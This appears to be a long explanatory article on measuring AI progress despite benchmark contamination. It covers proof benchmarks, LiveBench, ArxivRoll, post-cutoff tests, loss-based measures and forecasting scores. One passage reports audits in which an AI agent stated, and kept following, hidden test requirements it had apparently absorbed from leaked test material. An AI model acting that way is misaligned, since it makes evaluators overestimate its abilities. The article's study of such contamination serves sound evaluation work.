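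The answer was not public, so nobody could have memorized it, but its main idea was public. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), describe contamination in mathematics as a spectrum. At one end, the solution is already in the literature. Towards the other, the solver combines known results and techniques in a way that can count as real research. Adapting Schwartz's proof took considerable skill, but it is weaker evidence of originality than ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 5, about a random differential equation. The reviewers called that proof novel, and one of its intermediate results was stronger than the corresponding one in the human proof.

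### From the second batch to the third

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) kept the single attempt and the blind review. But the organisers changed the scoring to discourage wrong answers, as First Proof (2026) explained when it announced the results on 14 October. Reviewers could give a proof a negative score, while a system that declined to answer got zero. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

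| | Second batch, June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Correct if | Flawless or in need of minor revisions | Score of at least 0.5 |
| Penalty for a wrong answer | None | Negative score |
| ProofCouncil | 6 of 10, mainly using GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 of 10, using GPT-6 Astra and other models |
| OpenAI model tested directly | 5 of 10, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 7 of 10, GPT-6 Astra |

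Among the other entrants in October, the harness MerLean got four right and Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, got three. Humanize, built on the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K3, got none. Each problem was solved by at least one system.

Even the size of the improvement is uncertain. First Proof credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in June, which implies a June score of seven, but the reviewers passed six. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gave "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because some proofs were borderline.

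Chance could easily produce gains of this size. Together, GPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved 12 of the 20 problems. If GPT-6 Astra were no better than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the batches were equally hard, chance would put seven or more of those 12 correct answers in the third batch about a third of the time. The same calculation for ProofCouncil's rise from six to nine gives about 15%. The two gains are not independent evidence, since ProofCouncil relies heavily on the OpenAI models.

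The new rules could have raised or lowered the scores. Longer proofs may mean harder problems, and a proof with a small error might pass under one grading system and fail under the other. The penalty also gives systems a reason to decline problems they are unsure of. Siege declined five problems and got three of the five it tried right. Under the June rules, wrong guesses on the problems it declined would not have lowered its score.

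Comparisons within a batch are safer because every system faces the same problems and rules. ProofCouncil solved nine problems that Humanize did not. If the two were equally good, either would have been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those problems, and the chance of it being ProofCouncil all nine times would be about 1 in 500. The gap between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra is less clear. If ProofCouncil solved everything that Astra did, it solved only two more problems, and it would be the one to solve both a quarter of the time even if the two systems were equally good.

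A score on ten problems is also weak evidence of the success rate on research mathematics in general. Even for problems of this kind, nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. A human had also already found a fairly short proof of each problem, which is not true of research problems in general. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 problems still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the other four models solved none.

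The organisers could learn more about the change since June by giving the October problems to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as well. It came out months before those problems, so it cannot have trained on them if OpenAI has left it unchanged. The organisers would have to turn off web search, because the solutions are now public, and ask the reviewers to grade ten more proofs. Any difference between its score and GPT-6 Astra's would then come from the models and some luck, not from a change in the problems or rules.

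## Questions made from newly published documents

First Proof needed mathematicians to write each problem and grade each proof, so it produced only ten problems at a time. News articles, scientific papers and public datasets appear every day, and software can turn them into large numbers of test questions. What such a question measures depends on how much of the document the model sees.

Suppose a newspaper reports on 3 December 2026 that the council of Port Lorne, an invented town, has elected Ana Birk mayor by nine votes to six, replacing Tomas Reed. An evaluator could make three different tasks from this report.

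| Task | What the model receives | What it has to do | What this mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering from the document | The article and the question "By how many votes did Birk win?" | Subtract six from nine | Reading and reasoning |
| Answering without the document | "Who is the mayor of Port Lorne?" | Name Birk | Whether the model's knowledge is up to date |
| Predicting the text | The article up to "by nine votes to" | Give a high probability to "six" | How well the model predicts new writing of this kind |

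A model with a training cutoff of October 2026 could answer perfectly if given the article. Without the article or a web search, it would probably name Reed. It could still predict the text fairly well, because the losing side must have had fewer than nine votes.

### How LiveBench makes and grades questions

LiveBench, the rolling test by White and colleagues, mostly gives the model the text or data it needs. The version they presented at a conference in 2025 has 1,000 questions in 18 tasks across six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis.

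Besides scientific abstracts and film plots, the questions draw on news articles and public datasets. In one task, the model must summarize a recent article from *The Guardian* while following rules such as a word limit. In another, it receives a table from the data-sharing sites Kaggle or Socrata and must convert it to a different file format. The mathematics and coding questions come largely from contests.

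Some questions do not depend on anything new. For example, a program generates logic puzzles in which the model must work out which of three people in a line has which hobby. Although a newly generated puzzle cannot be in the training data, that data could contain thousands of similar puzzles.

Software grades every LiveBench answer against a known solution. White and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because language models make grading mistakes and tend to favor their own answers. They found that two GPT-4 models did much better on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that GPT-4 grades, than on LiveBench.

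Automatic grading is limited to tasks whose answers software can check. For the *Guardian* tasks, the software checks only whether a response follows the rules, so a summary that gets the article wrong but stays within the word limit can earn full marks. Models must also present their answers in a set format, so part of every score reflects the ability to follow instructions.

The overall score is the average of the six category scores, so it can hide large differences between models within a category. OpenAI's o1-preview led the 2025 version with 64.7, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 58.5, but on coding Claude scored 67.1 and o1-preview scored 50.8.

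### Updates to LiveBench

LiveBench's updates were slower than the planned replacement of a sixth of the questions each month. The first update added 90 questions and replaced none, and the second replaced 132, all in mathematics. White and colleagues record only these two updates, although their results include a version of GPT-4o from 20 November 2024, five months after LiveBench appeared.

Among models that stayed on the ranking throughout, average scores fell by about 1.2% between the original questions and the latest set. Because the models were the same, the drop is a direct estimate of question-pool drift and means the test became slightly harder.

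The order of the models hardly changed between successive versions, with a rank correlation above 0.997, where 1 would mean an identical order. This is less reassuring because successive versions shared most of their questions, with 868 of the 1,000 carried over at the second update. A better check would compare the models' ranking on the 132 questions that were replaced with their ranking on the replacements.

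White and colleagues first called LiveBench "contamination-free" and later changed this to "contamination-limited", which fits the design better. Even on the planned schedule, only the newest sixth of the questions is private, and only for a month, so a developer could train on the rest. Some of the mathematics questions came from 2023 contests. White and colleagues reworded them and reordered the answers, but a model with a later cutoff could still have seen the originals. Developers can also receive the private questions, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model through its developer's service has to send the questions to that developer.

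Recent evidence suggests that hidden test material reaches models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes audits of an AI agent that, in 23% of its attempts, stated hidden test requirements nobody had given it. Its predecessor never did this. The newer agent kept following the requirements even after the auditors changed the task to contradict them.

LiveBench has grown since the 2025 version. In May 2026, *Position* (2026), a paper about claims of state-of-the-art results, used LiveBench scores for 58 models on 21 datasets in seven categories. As with LiveCodeBench, the newest models could have trained on any of these questions that were public before their training cutoffs.

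### ArxivRoll's private questions

ArxivRoll is a series of single-use tests made from papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work before journals publish it. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a plan to build a new test every six months. They keep each test private until they have run the models on it, then publish it and treat it as expired.

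Their software picks a passage from a paper, avoiding those full of formulas and tables, and turns it into one of three kinds of multiple-choice question:

- **Sequencing:** the software shuffles the sentences, and the model chooses the correct order.
- **Cloze:** the software removes some sentences, and the model chooses which one belongs in each gap.
- **Prediction:** the model chooses the real continuation of the passage from a list that includes three false ones.

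Nobody has to write or grade these questions, but a model can answer some of them without understanding the science. For example, a sentence beginning "Each layer has" probably follows the one that introduces the layers.

Liang and colleagues generated 32 versions of the test from the same computer science papers to check that the random choices in this process had little effect. The accuracy of one small model, Llama 3 8B, varied by about 2.5 percentage points. They also compared ArxivRoll's ranking of models with that of Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlations were 0.76 for sequencing, 0.61 for cloze and 0.73 for prediction.

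### ArxivRoll's measures of overestimation

Liang and colleagues introduce two "rugged scores". One compares a model's score on a public benchmark, *P*, with its score on a private ArxivRoll test in the same field, *Q*:

2 × (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*)

They average this over several fields and add a similar term for tests that have no counterpart in the same field. A model that scored 75% on a public benchmark and 25% on the private test would get 1.0 for that pair. Across 14 models, the total ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, with the largest values in the Qwen and Phi families. In some families, including Phi, newer models did better on the private questions but also had a larger gap between public and private scores.

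Liang and colleagues interpret a large gap as a sign that public benchmarks overestimate the model. However, a model that had never seen any test questions would also have a large gap if the private test were harder. Sequencing questions are hard enough that many models score near 25%, the expected score from guessing among four orders.

Several models scored far below that. On sequencing, Qwen3-14B got about 5% and Phi-4-Reasoning about 2%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got about 30%. This is probably because Liang and colleagues limited each answer to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and required an exact match. A model that begins by writing out its reasoning would reach the limit before answering. If this reduced the private score in the example above from 25% to 5%, the rugged score would rise from 1.0 to 1.75 with no change in contamination. Phi-1 and Phi-3-mini also scored well below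 chance, which may explain part of the Phi family's large gaps.

The other rugged score measures how much a model's private scores vary between fields such as physics and economics. A large spread is meant to show that the developer trained the model heavily in some fields and neglected others. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B had the largest spread, at 1.30 points. Its sequencing scores have margins of error of 0.8 to 1.6 points in each field, so chance alone could produce a spread of about this size.

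Liang and colleagues also concluded that the best downloadable models rival commercial ones. On sequencing, Kimi K2 averaged about 42% over the eight fields and Claude Sonnet 4 about 43%. But judging by the margins of error, each model answered only about 35 to 50 questions per field, so each average has a standard error of two to three points. The models could be equally good, or one could be several points better.

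The questions may also have been newer than the papers they were made from. Liang and colleagues called this set "2024b" but used it to test models released in 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2. If the papers date from 2024, these models could have trained on them, which would be derivative contamination. A model that had memorized a paper could more easily put its sentences in order.

### Old knowledge and weak reasoning

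*AntiLeakBench* avoids this problem by starting from facts that changed after a model's training cutoff. Its software finds such a fact, builds documents that support the new answer and then writes the question. It uses only questions with short factual answers, because the facts each one requires can be specified exactly. Writing a summary or a computer program requires too many pieces of knowledge to check them all.

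Some questions require the model to combine several facts. In the Port Lorne example, a question might ask which country the mayor comes from. If the evaluator supplies documents about the election and about Birk, the question tests reading and reasoning. Without them, it also tests whether the model's training data covered the election.

FreshQA, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2023, is an earlier test of current knowledge. Of its 600 questions, some have answers that never change, some have answers that change slowly or quickly, and some rest on a false assumption. The researchers keep the questions and update the answers as the world changes, so the same question can have a new correct answer every few months.

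A low score on such questions is weak evidence of poor reasoning. Suppose Reed comes from Chile and Birk from Norway. A model that answers "Chile" has combined two facts correctly, but one of them is out of date. Evaluators can separate these mistakes from others by keeping the old answers and counting how often a model gives them.

Asking each question with and without the document is another way to separate the two. Imagine an older and a newer model with these scores on 100 questions about recent changes:

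| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 90% |
| Newer model | 75% | 91% |

The newer model has far more information about recent events but is hardly any better at answering from a text. Someone who saw only the scores without documents might mistake a 45-point gain from newer training data for a large improvement in reasoning. The older model's score would also keep falling as more facts changed, even if the model stayed the same.

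Some ambiguity remains even when the model is given the document. A model may read that Birk won and still answer "Reed" because it relies on what it learned in training. An evaluator would have to look at the wrong answers to recognise this as a failure to use the document.

### Measuring how well a model predicts new text

Evaluators can also use a new document without writing any questions. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, an evaluator can look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results:

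average loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th token. Lower loss means better prediction. Suppose the Port Lorne article follows "by nine votes" with "to six on Tuesday".

| Token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| to | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| six | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| on | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Tuesday | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The total loss is 4.61 and the average is 1.15. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, about 3.2 here. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. Half of the total loss comes from "six", which the model could not have predicted.

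The same total gives a compression rate, because a program can use a model's predictions to store text in less space. *Quantifying LLM Base Model Quality through Compression* divides the total loss by 8 × *B* × ln 2, where *B* is the text's length in bytes. These four words take up 18 bytes, including spaces, so the program could shrink them to about 4.6% of their original size.

Compression rates are easier to compare between models than loss per token, because models divide text into tokens differently. If another model divided the same words into three tokens and had the same total loss of 4.61, its average loss per token would be 1.54, so it would look worse despite predicting the text equally well. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a correction for this effect.

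Because new text appears constantly, researchers can plot these measures month by month. Cheng and colleagues did this with versions of Wikipedia pages to estimate cutoffs. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Yucheng Li and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on text from 83 months between 2017 and 2023. Many compressed text from after their training cutoffs less well than earlier text. They had particular trouble with new news articles and code, but did well on new scientific papers.

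Such a decline is ambiguous in the same way as a low score on recent facts. New articles contain names and events that the model has never seen, which raises its loss even if its language and reasoning abilities are unchanged. Some months' news is also harder to predict than others'. As with contest problems, a second model with a later cutoff can help separate these causes.

### OpenAI's loss figures

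In November 2026, OpenAI published a rare series of loss figures for its models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the average loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability the models gave the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

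Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the series in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The series covers 13 models, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. OpenAI held this text out of the training data, but held-out text is not necessarily new. A developer can hold out a file that is years old and train on other versions of it or on similar files from the same project.

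The text is newer than the training data of all 13 models only if every line was written after the latest model's cutoff. Unless OpenAI can show that, the series is a held-out test rather than a dated one. Recent text would also make the older models harder to judge, since they might do worse just because they had never seen the newer programming tools in the code.

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The improvement is large, but the change in pace could have several causes.

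One explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up its main training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last.

The figures may also contain a measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens with GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, a loss of 0.91 would become 0.96 with no change in prediction quality. That increase equals more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The new tokenization could therefore have hidden real improvement before 2026 and made the later acceleration look too large. It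 could not have caused the break itself, because GPT-4o came out in 2024. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out text sample is small.

Even an accurate loss series covers only the main training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He considers loss excellent for forecasting a model's strength after the main training, but sees drawbacks in using it as a safety limit.

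Two broader capability indexes show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss figures. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized in December 2026 that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting text without an equally sudden rise in its task scores.

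## Experiments that rewrite dated questions

When evaluators make questions from new documents, their wording can determine whether a post-cutoff drop appears. The evidence comes from experiments in which language models write questions from research papers or reword older questions.

### Questions made from theorems

*RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) is a rolling test built from theorems in research papers. Software looks for theorems with one exact answer, and a language model turns them into questions. For example, a theorem that there are *n*²/4 + 1 permutations of a certain kind becomes a question about how many there are. The model under test also receives the text of the paper up to the theorem. Few theorems are suitable. The software made 280 questions from 14,747 theorems in papers from May to September 2022, after a language model had removed questions whose answers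 were easy to guess or obvious from the text.

GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all did better on papers from 2025, after their training cutoffs, than on papers from 2022. Memory of the older papers should have had the opposite effect. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues doubted that mathematics had become easier. They suggested that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from just before their cutoffs and so knew current topics better. If so, this familiarity could have hidden a benefit from remembering the older papers.

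### Eight models over 26 months

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, adapted this method to check month by month for a drop in performance after the models' cutoffs. They started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025 and ended up with 1,643 questions from 1,098 of them. They discarded any problem that needed fewer than six steps of reasoning. They tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek.

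Scores were on average 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff than before it (95% interval 0.61 to 3.78). The mathematics results were mixed:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 32.8% | 35.0% | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | July 2024 | 33.0% | 35.8% | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | August 2024 | 27.9% | 29.4% | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 39.3% | 42.4% | +3.1 |
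| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 24.4% | 19.2% | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | 19.2% | 23.3% | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 49.1% | 45.6% | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 48.8% | 50.4% | +1.6 |

These changes average only 0.8 points, so physics probably accounts for most of the overall rise. If the 856 mathematics questions were spread evenly over the 26 months, each change has a standard error of about three to four points, so chance could explain any one of them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini have the same cutoff and therefore the same "before" and "after" questions, yet one model improved and the other got worse.

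The average is more informative than any single change, but all eight models answered the same questions, and the newer questions may have been easier. The researchers acknowledge this possibility. The number of papers on arXiv has grown quickly, and more of the recent papers may contain trivial results.

In the first version of the study, the team concluded that questions needing several steps of reasoning resist contamination, and recommended them over collecting new questions. The later version, *Test of Time*, adds several experiments and concludes more cautiously that whether a drop appears depends heavily on how the questions are made.

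### The same comparison with other questions

In one of the added experiments, models had to fill in words missing from the abstracts of arXiv papers. This time, scores were mostly lower for papers from after the cutoff, although some of the drops were small. A natural explanation is that the models remembered the older abstracts, but unfamiliar terms and topics in the newer ones could also lower scores, as they can when a model predicts new articles.

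The team also rewrote the 400 problems in LiveCodeBench's first release, where Jain and colleagues had found lower scores on problems published after models' training cutoffs. They used OpenAI's o4-mini to change the names, setting and test-case values while keeping the method of solution. For example, a problem about matching round brackets became one about square brackets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop on the rewritten problems. The researchers show this result in a graph, without exact figures. They could not retest DeepSeek's 33B model, which had shown the largest drop, because its developer had withdrawn it. GPT-4o's cutoff of November 2023 also left only about four months of later problems, so noise could have hidden a moderate drop.

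For a third comparison, the team turned event descriptions from Wikipedia's current events pages into multiple-choice questions. Then o4-mini reworded each question but left the answer choices alone.

| Model | Post-cutoff drop, original wording | Post-cutoff drop, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.65 points | 0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | 1.04 points | −2.81 points (a rise) |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.59 points | 4.99 points |

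Rewording the questions reduced all three drops, but GPT-4o mini's was still about two-thirds of its original size. Zhang, Dev and colleagues call all three original drops significant, which is doubtful for GPT-4's drop of 1.04 points. If GPT-4 got about half the questions right, the team would have needed roughly 18,000 questions from each period to distinguish a drop that small from chance.

Some drop in performance is normal on questions about recent events, even if the test questions never leaked. Knowing about an event should help a model answer a question about it however the question is worded, which may be why GPT-4o mini's drop did not disappear.

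### Tracing answers to training documents

The team then tried to measure how much a model's answers depend on particular documents. In principle, a researcher could remove one document from the training data, train the model again and see whether its answer became less likely. Doing this for thousands of documents would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model instead:

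influence ≈ −∇*f* · (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ · ∇*L*

Here *f* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, and *L* is the model's loss on the training document. Each ∇ lists, for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), how much that quantity would change if the parameter increased slightly. *G* accounts for how firmly the other training data holds the parameters in place, and *λI* keeps the calculation stable. A document has a positive influence if training harder on it would shift the parameters in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

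The estimate involves many approximations, but it picks out documents that affect accuracy. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the most influential documents from a set used for extra training and repeated the training. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues applied the method to OLMo 2 7B Instruct, a model with public training data. They chose 40 arXiv papers from that data and made one fill-in question and one model-written question from each. For every question, they ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents, including the 40 papers, by influence.

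| | Fill-in question | Model-written question |
|---|---|---|
| Source paper ranked first | 77.5% (31 of 40) | 17.5% (7 of 40) |
| Source paper in the top three | 100% (40 of 40) | 25% (10 of 40) |

The difference is too large to be due to chance. But even 17.5% is far above the 0.01% expected from a random ranking, so some of the model-written questions are still strongly connected to their source.

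The fill-in result comes partly from the method itself, because the right answer to a fill-in question is a piece of the paper's own text, and training on that text directly makes those words more likely. The answer to a reasoning question can draw on many documents. Ruis and colleagues studied 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions with two models from the company Cohere. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions, but almost never for the mathematical ones. Documents that showed how to do a type of calculation tended to influence the model's answers to many questions of that type. A low rank for the source paper may therefore mean that the model is using a general method, not that rewriting has stopped it from recalling a memorized answer.

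The researchers describe the 40 papers as evidence that performance on contaminated questions does not always drop after the training cutoff. The experiment cannot show this directly, because all the papers were in the training data and there was no later group for comparison.

### Why the drop might disappear

Rewriting a question may prevent a model from recalling something useful it has stored, such as the solution to a contest problem. In that case, the score on the rewritten question is a better measure of ability.

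Alternatively, the model's memory may have helped only with reproducing wording. Someone who has memorized an abstract can fill in its missing words without being able to work out the theorem. This explanation fits the arXiv experiments, where the fill-in and theorem questions require quite different answers. It fits LiveCodeBench less well, because both versions of a problem require essentially the same program.

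Rewriting may also change how hard the questions are. If it makes the older questions harder or the newer ones easier, the drop can vanish while the benefit of memory remains. This could happen by accident when a language model screens the questions, because a model that remembers an older paper may answer its questions easily and reject them as too easy. The remaining older questions would then be harder than the newer ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, which helped to make the arXiv questions, has a cutoff of June 2024, in the middle of the 26 months.

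### Experiments with deliberate contamination

Researchers can test the first explanation by training a model on questions and then rewording them. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, did this with ten models, five benchmarks and 20 ways of changing the questions. They first used three detection methods to select models with no sign of having seen the benchmarks. They scored each kind of change in two ways:

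- **Fidelity** is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, with the original and the changed version.
- **Resistance** is the share of changed questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

Light rewording hardly helped. Replacing words with synonyms left resistance on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K at 0.748, meaning that training on the original questions changed about a quarter of the results with or without the rewording. Writing new questions that asked for analysis of the same material worked better, raising resistance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 0.882 to 0.970. But fidelity was only 0.666, so the new questions no longer measured quite the same thing as the originals.

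The LiveCodeBench rewrites were also light, so these results make it less likely that blocking recall alone explains why the drop disappeared. However, translating the questions in RepliQA, a benchmark about invented people and places, into Chinese raised resistance from 0.709 to 0.966. Also, none of the five benchmarks involved programming, and the models saw the questions during brief extra training rather than among trillions of other words.

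In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) came closer to ordinary contamination by inserting test questions into the main training data of small models, zero to 256 times each. One of the tests was WinoGrande, in which a model chooses which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence. When the researchers presented the memorized questions in a different format, the models did worse on them than on questions they had never seen. A model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions also failed to answer the originals, but a model trained on paraphrased biographies could supply personal details in reply to new queries. Models of this size, at least, seem to recall facts after rewording better than they recall answers to test questions.

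In other cases, training on reworded questions can raise a model's accuracy. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the problems in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, its accuracy rose by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other. Training on reworded copies instead raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the first half and 7.2 points on the other. With reworded copies, the model seems to have improved at this type of problem more than it memorized particular answers.

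### An experiment to separate the explanations

A stronger experiment would combine these designs. Researchers could train two copies of an open model on the same data, but add a random half of a set of papers or contest problems to one copy's data. They would then test both copies on the original questions, the rewritten questions, and the rewritten questions with a reminder of the source that does not reveal the answer, such as the paper's title or the problem's original name.

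| Explanation | Copy without the added material | Advantage of the other copy on rewritten questions | Advantage with a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting blocks recall | Scores about the same on both versions | Disappears | Returns |
| Memory helps only with wording | Scores about the same on both versions | Disappears | Does not return |
| Rewriting changes difficulty | Score changes, by different amounts for older and newer questions | Remains | Remains |

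The comparison would not depend on dates, because chance would decide which questions one copy had seen. More than one explanation could be right, and the answer could differ between programming, mathematics and current events.

### Why no drop does not prove a clean test

Zhang, Dev and colleagues state explicitly that they do not take the lack of a drop as proof that a model has not seen the material. A post-cutoff drop combines several effects:

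drop = benefit of memory on older questions − benefit on newer questions + extra difficulty of newer questions

Suppose memory adds eight points to a model's score on older questions and nothing on newer ones, but the newer questions are ten points easier. The score will then rise by two points after the cutoff, even though memory is inflating the score on older questions. The average rise in the arXiv experiment was about this size.

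The benefit can also extend to newer questions. Spiesberger and colleagues added artificial duplicates of some test problems to Olmo 3's training data, which raised its score by 16.9 points on those problems and by 11.4 points on the rest of the test. If the duplicated problems had been the "before" questions and the rest the "after" questions, memory and practice would have added only 5.5 points to the drop between them, about a third of the real inflation in the "before" score.

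Nobody appears to have repeated the rewriting experiments directly, and researchers still find it reassuring when a model's scores don't drop on questions from after its cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did as well or better on questions with sources from after their cutoffs, and concluded that contamination was unlikely to explain the scores. But GPT-5.2 scored 72.6% on the later questions and 51.0% on the earlier ones. Lack of memory cannot raise a score by more than 20 points, so the later questions were probably much easier for the model, and a difference that large could hide a substantial benefit from memory. The comparison for GPT-5.4 included only three later questions.

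*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) found a similar rise when models extracted information from news articles. GPT-5 was 86.7% accurate on 27 articles from after the cutoff, compared with 80.0% on all 60. The study attributes the difference to the newer articles, which mostly came from major outlets and had a more uniform structure.

Comparing tasks of similar difficulty helps separate the effect of date from that of difficulty. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover the findings of published papers, compares earlier and later tasks within easy, medium and hard groups. An agent using GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on those from after it. The corresponding scores were 38.6 and 31.7 on medium tasks, and 18.2 and 22.5 on hard ones. Scores did not drop consistently, but dividing 40 tasks into six groups leaves fewer than seven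 in each on average.

Larger samples would narrow the margin of error but would not remove other differences between the periods. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 1.6 points higher on earlier periods, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. According to the paper, this interval does not put an upper limit on the effect of contamination, because the periods also differed in the number of papers and perhaps in topic difficulty.

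Methods that look inside the model can miss contamination too. *Excess Separability* (2026) examined a small model that had trained on test questions 50 times each and had demonstrably memorized them. It found no simple pattern in the model's internal activity that distinguished those questions from unseen ones.

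## Forecasts of events that have not yet happened

Comparing older and newer questions leaves some doubt about what a model has already seen. Questions about future events remove most of that doubt because their answers do not exist yet, but a model's score can still improve for reasons other than better judgment.

Suppose an evaluator asks in June 2027 whether Ana Birk, mayor of the fictional town of Port Lorne since December 2026, will still be in office in September. A model with a training cutoff of October 2026 has no data from her time as mayor, while one with a cutoff of March 2027 may have data showing that her party has split. The newer model could give a better forecast just because its training data is more recent. A system with good web search might find last week's report that she is ill. And if the odds on a prediction market, where people bet on events, imply a 94% chance that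 she stays, a system can submit 94% without any analysis.

All of this is good for people who only want accurate forecasts, but it is a problem for researchers who want to know whether a new model reasons better than the last one.

### The Brier score and the Brier Index

Most forecasting tests of AI use the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Evaluators average the scores over all questions, and a lower average is better. Someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

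Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they actually believe, a property statisticians call strictly proper. Lower scores are better. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average, while exaggerating to 1.0 or hedging at 0.6 scores 0.20. The best possible score depends on the questions, since nobody can expect to do better than 0.16 on such events.

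Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a version on which higher is better:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On the Brier Index, perfect foresight scores 100, answering 0.5 to every question scores 50, and a Brier score of 0.16 converts to 60. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side every time but scores only 51.

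The Index ranks forecasters in the same order as the average Brier score. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that it was also strictly proper, but withdrew that claim on 5 March 2026. On a single question about an event with an 80% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 80% scores 68 Index points on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 80. This incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears when evaluators average the Brier scores of hundreds of questions before taking the square root.

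### A round of ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a rolling test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The paper *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 1,000 questions in each round. Rounds now have 500, half from markets and half from data series.

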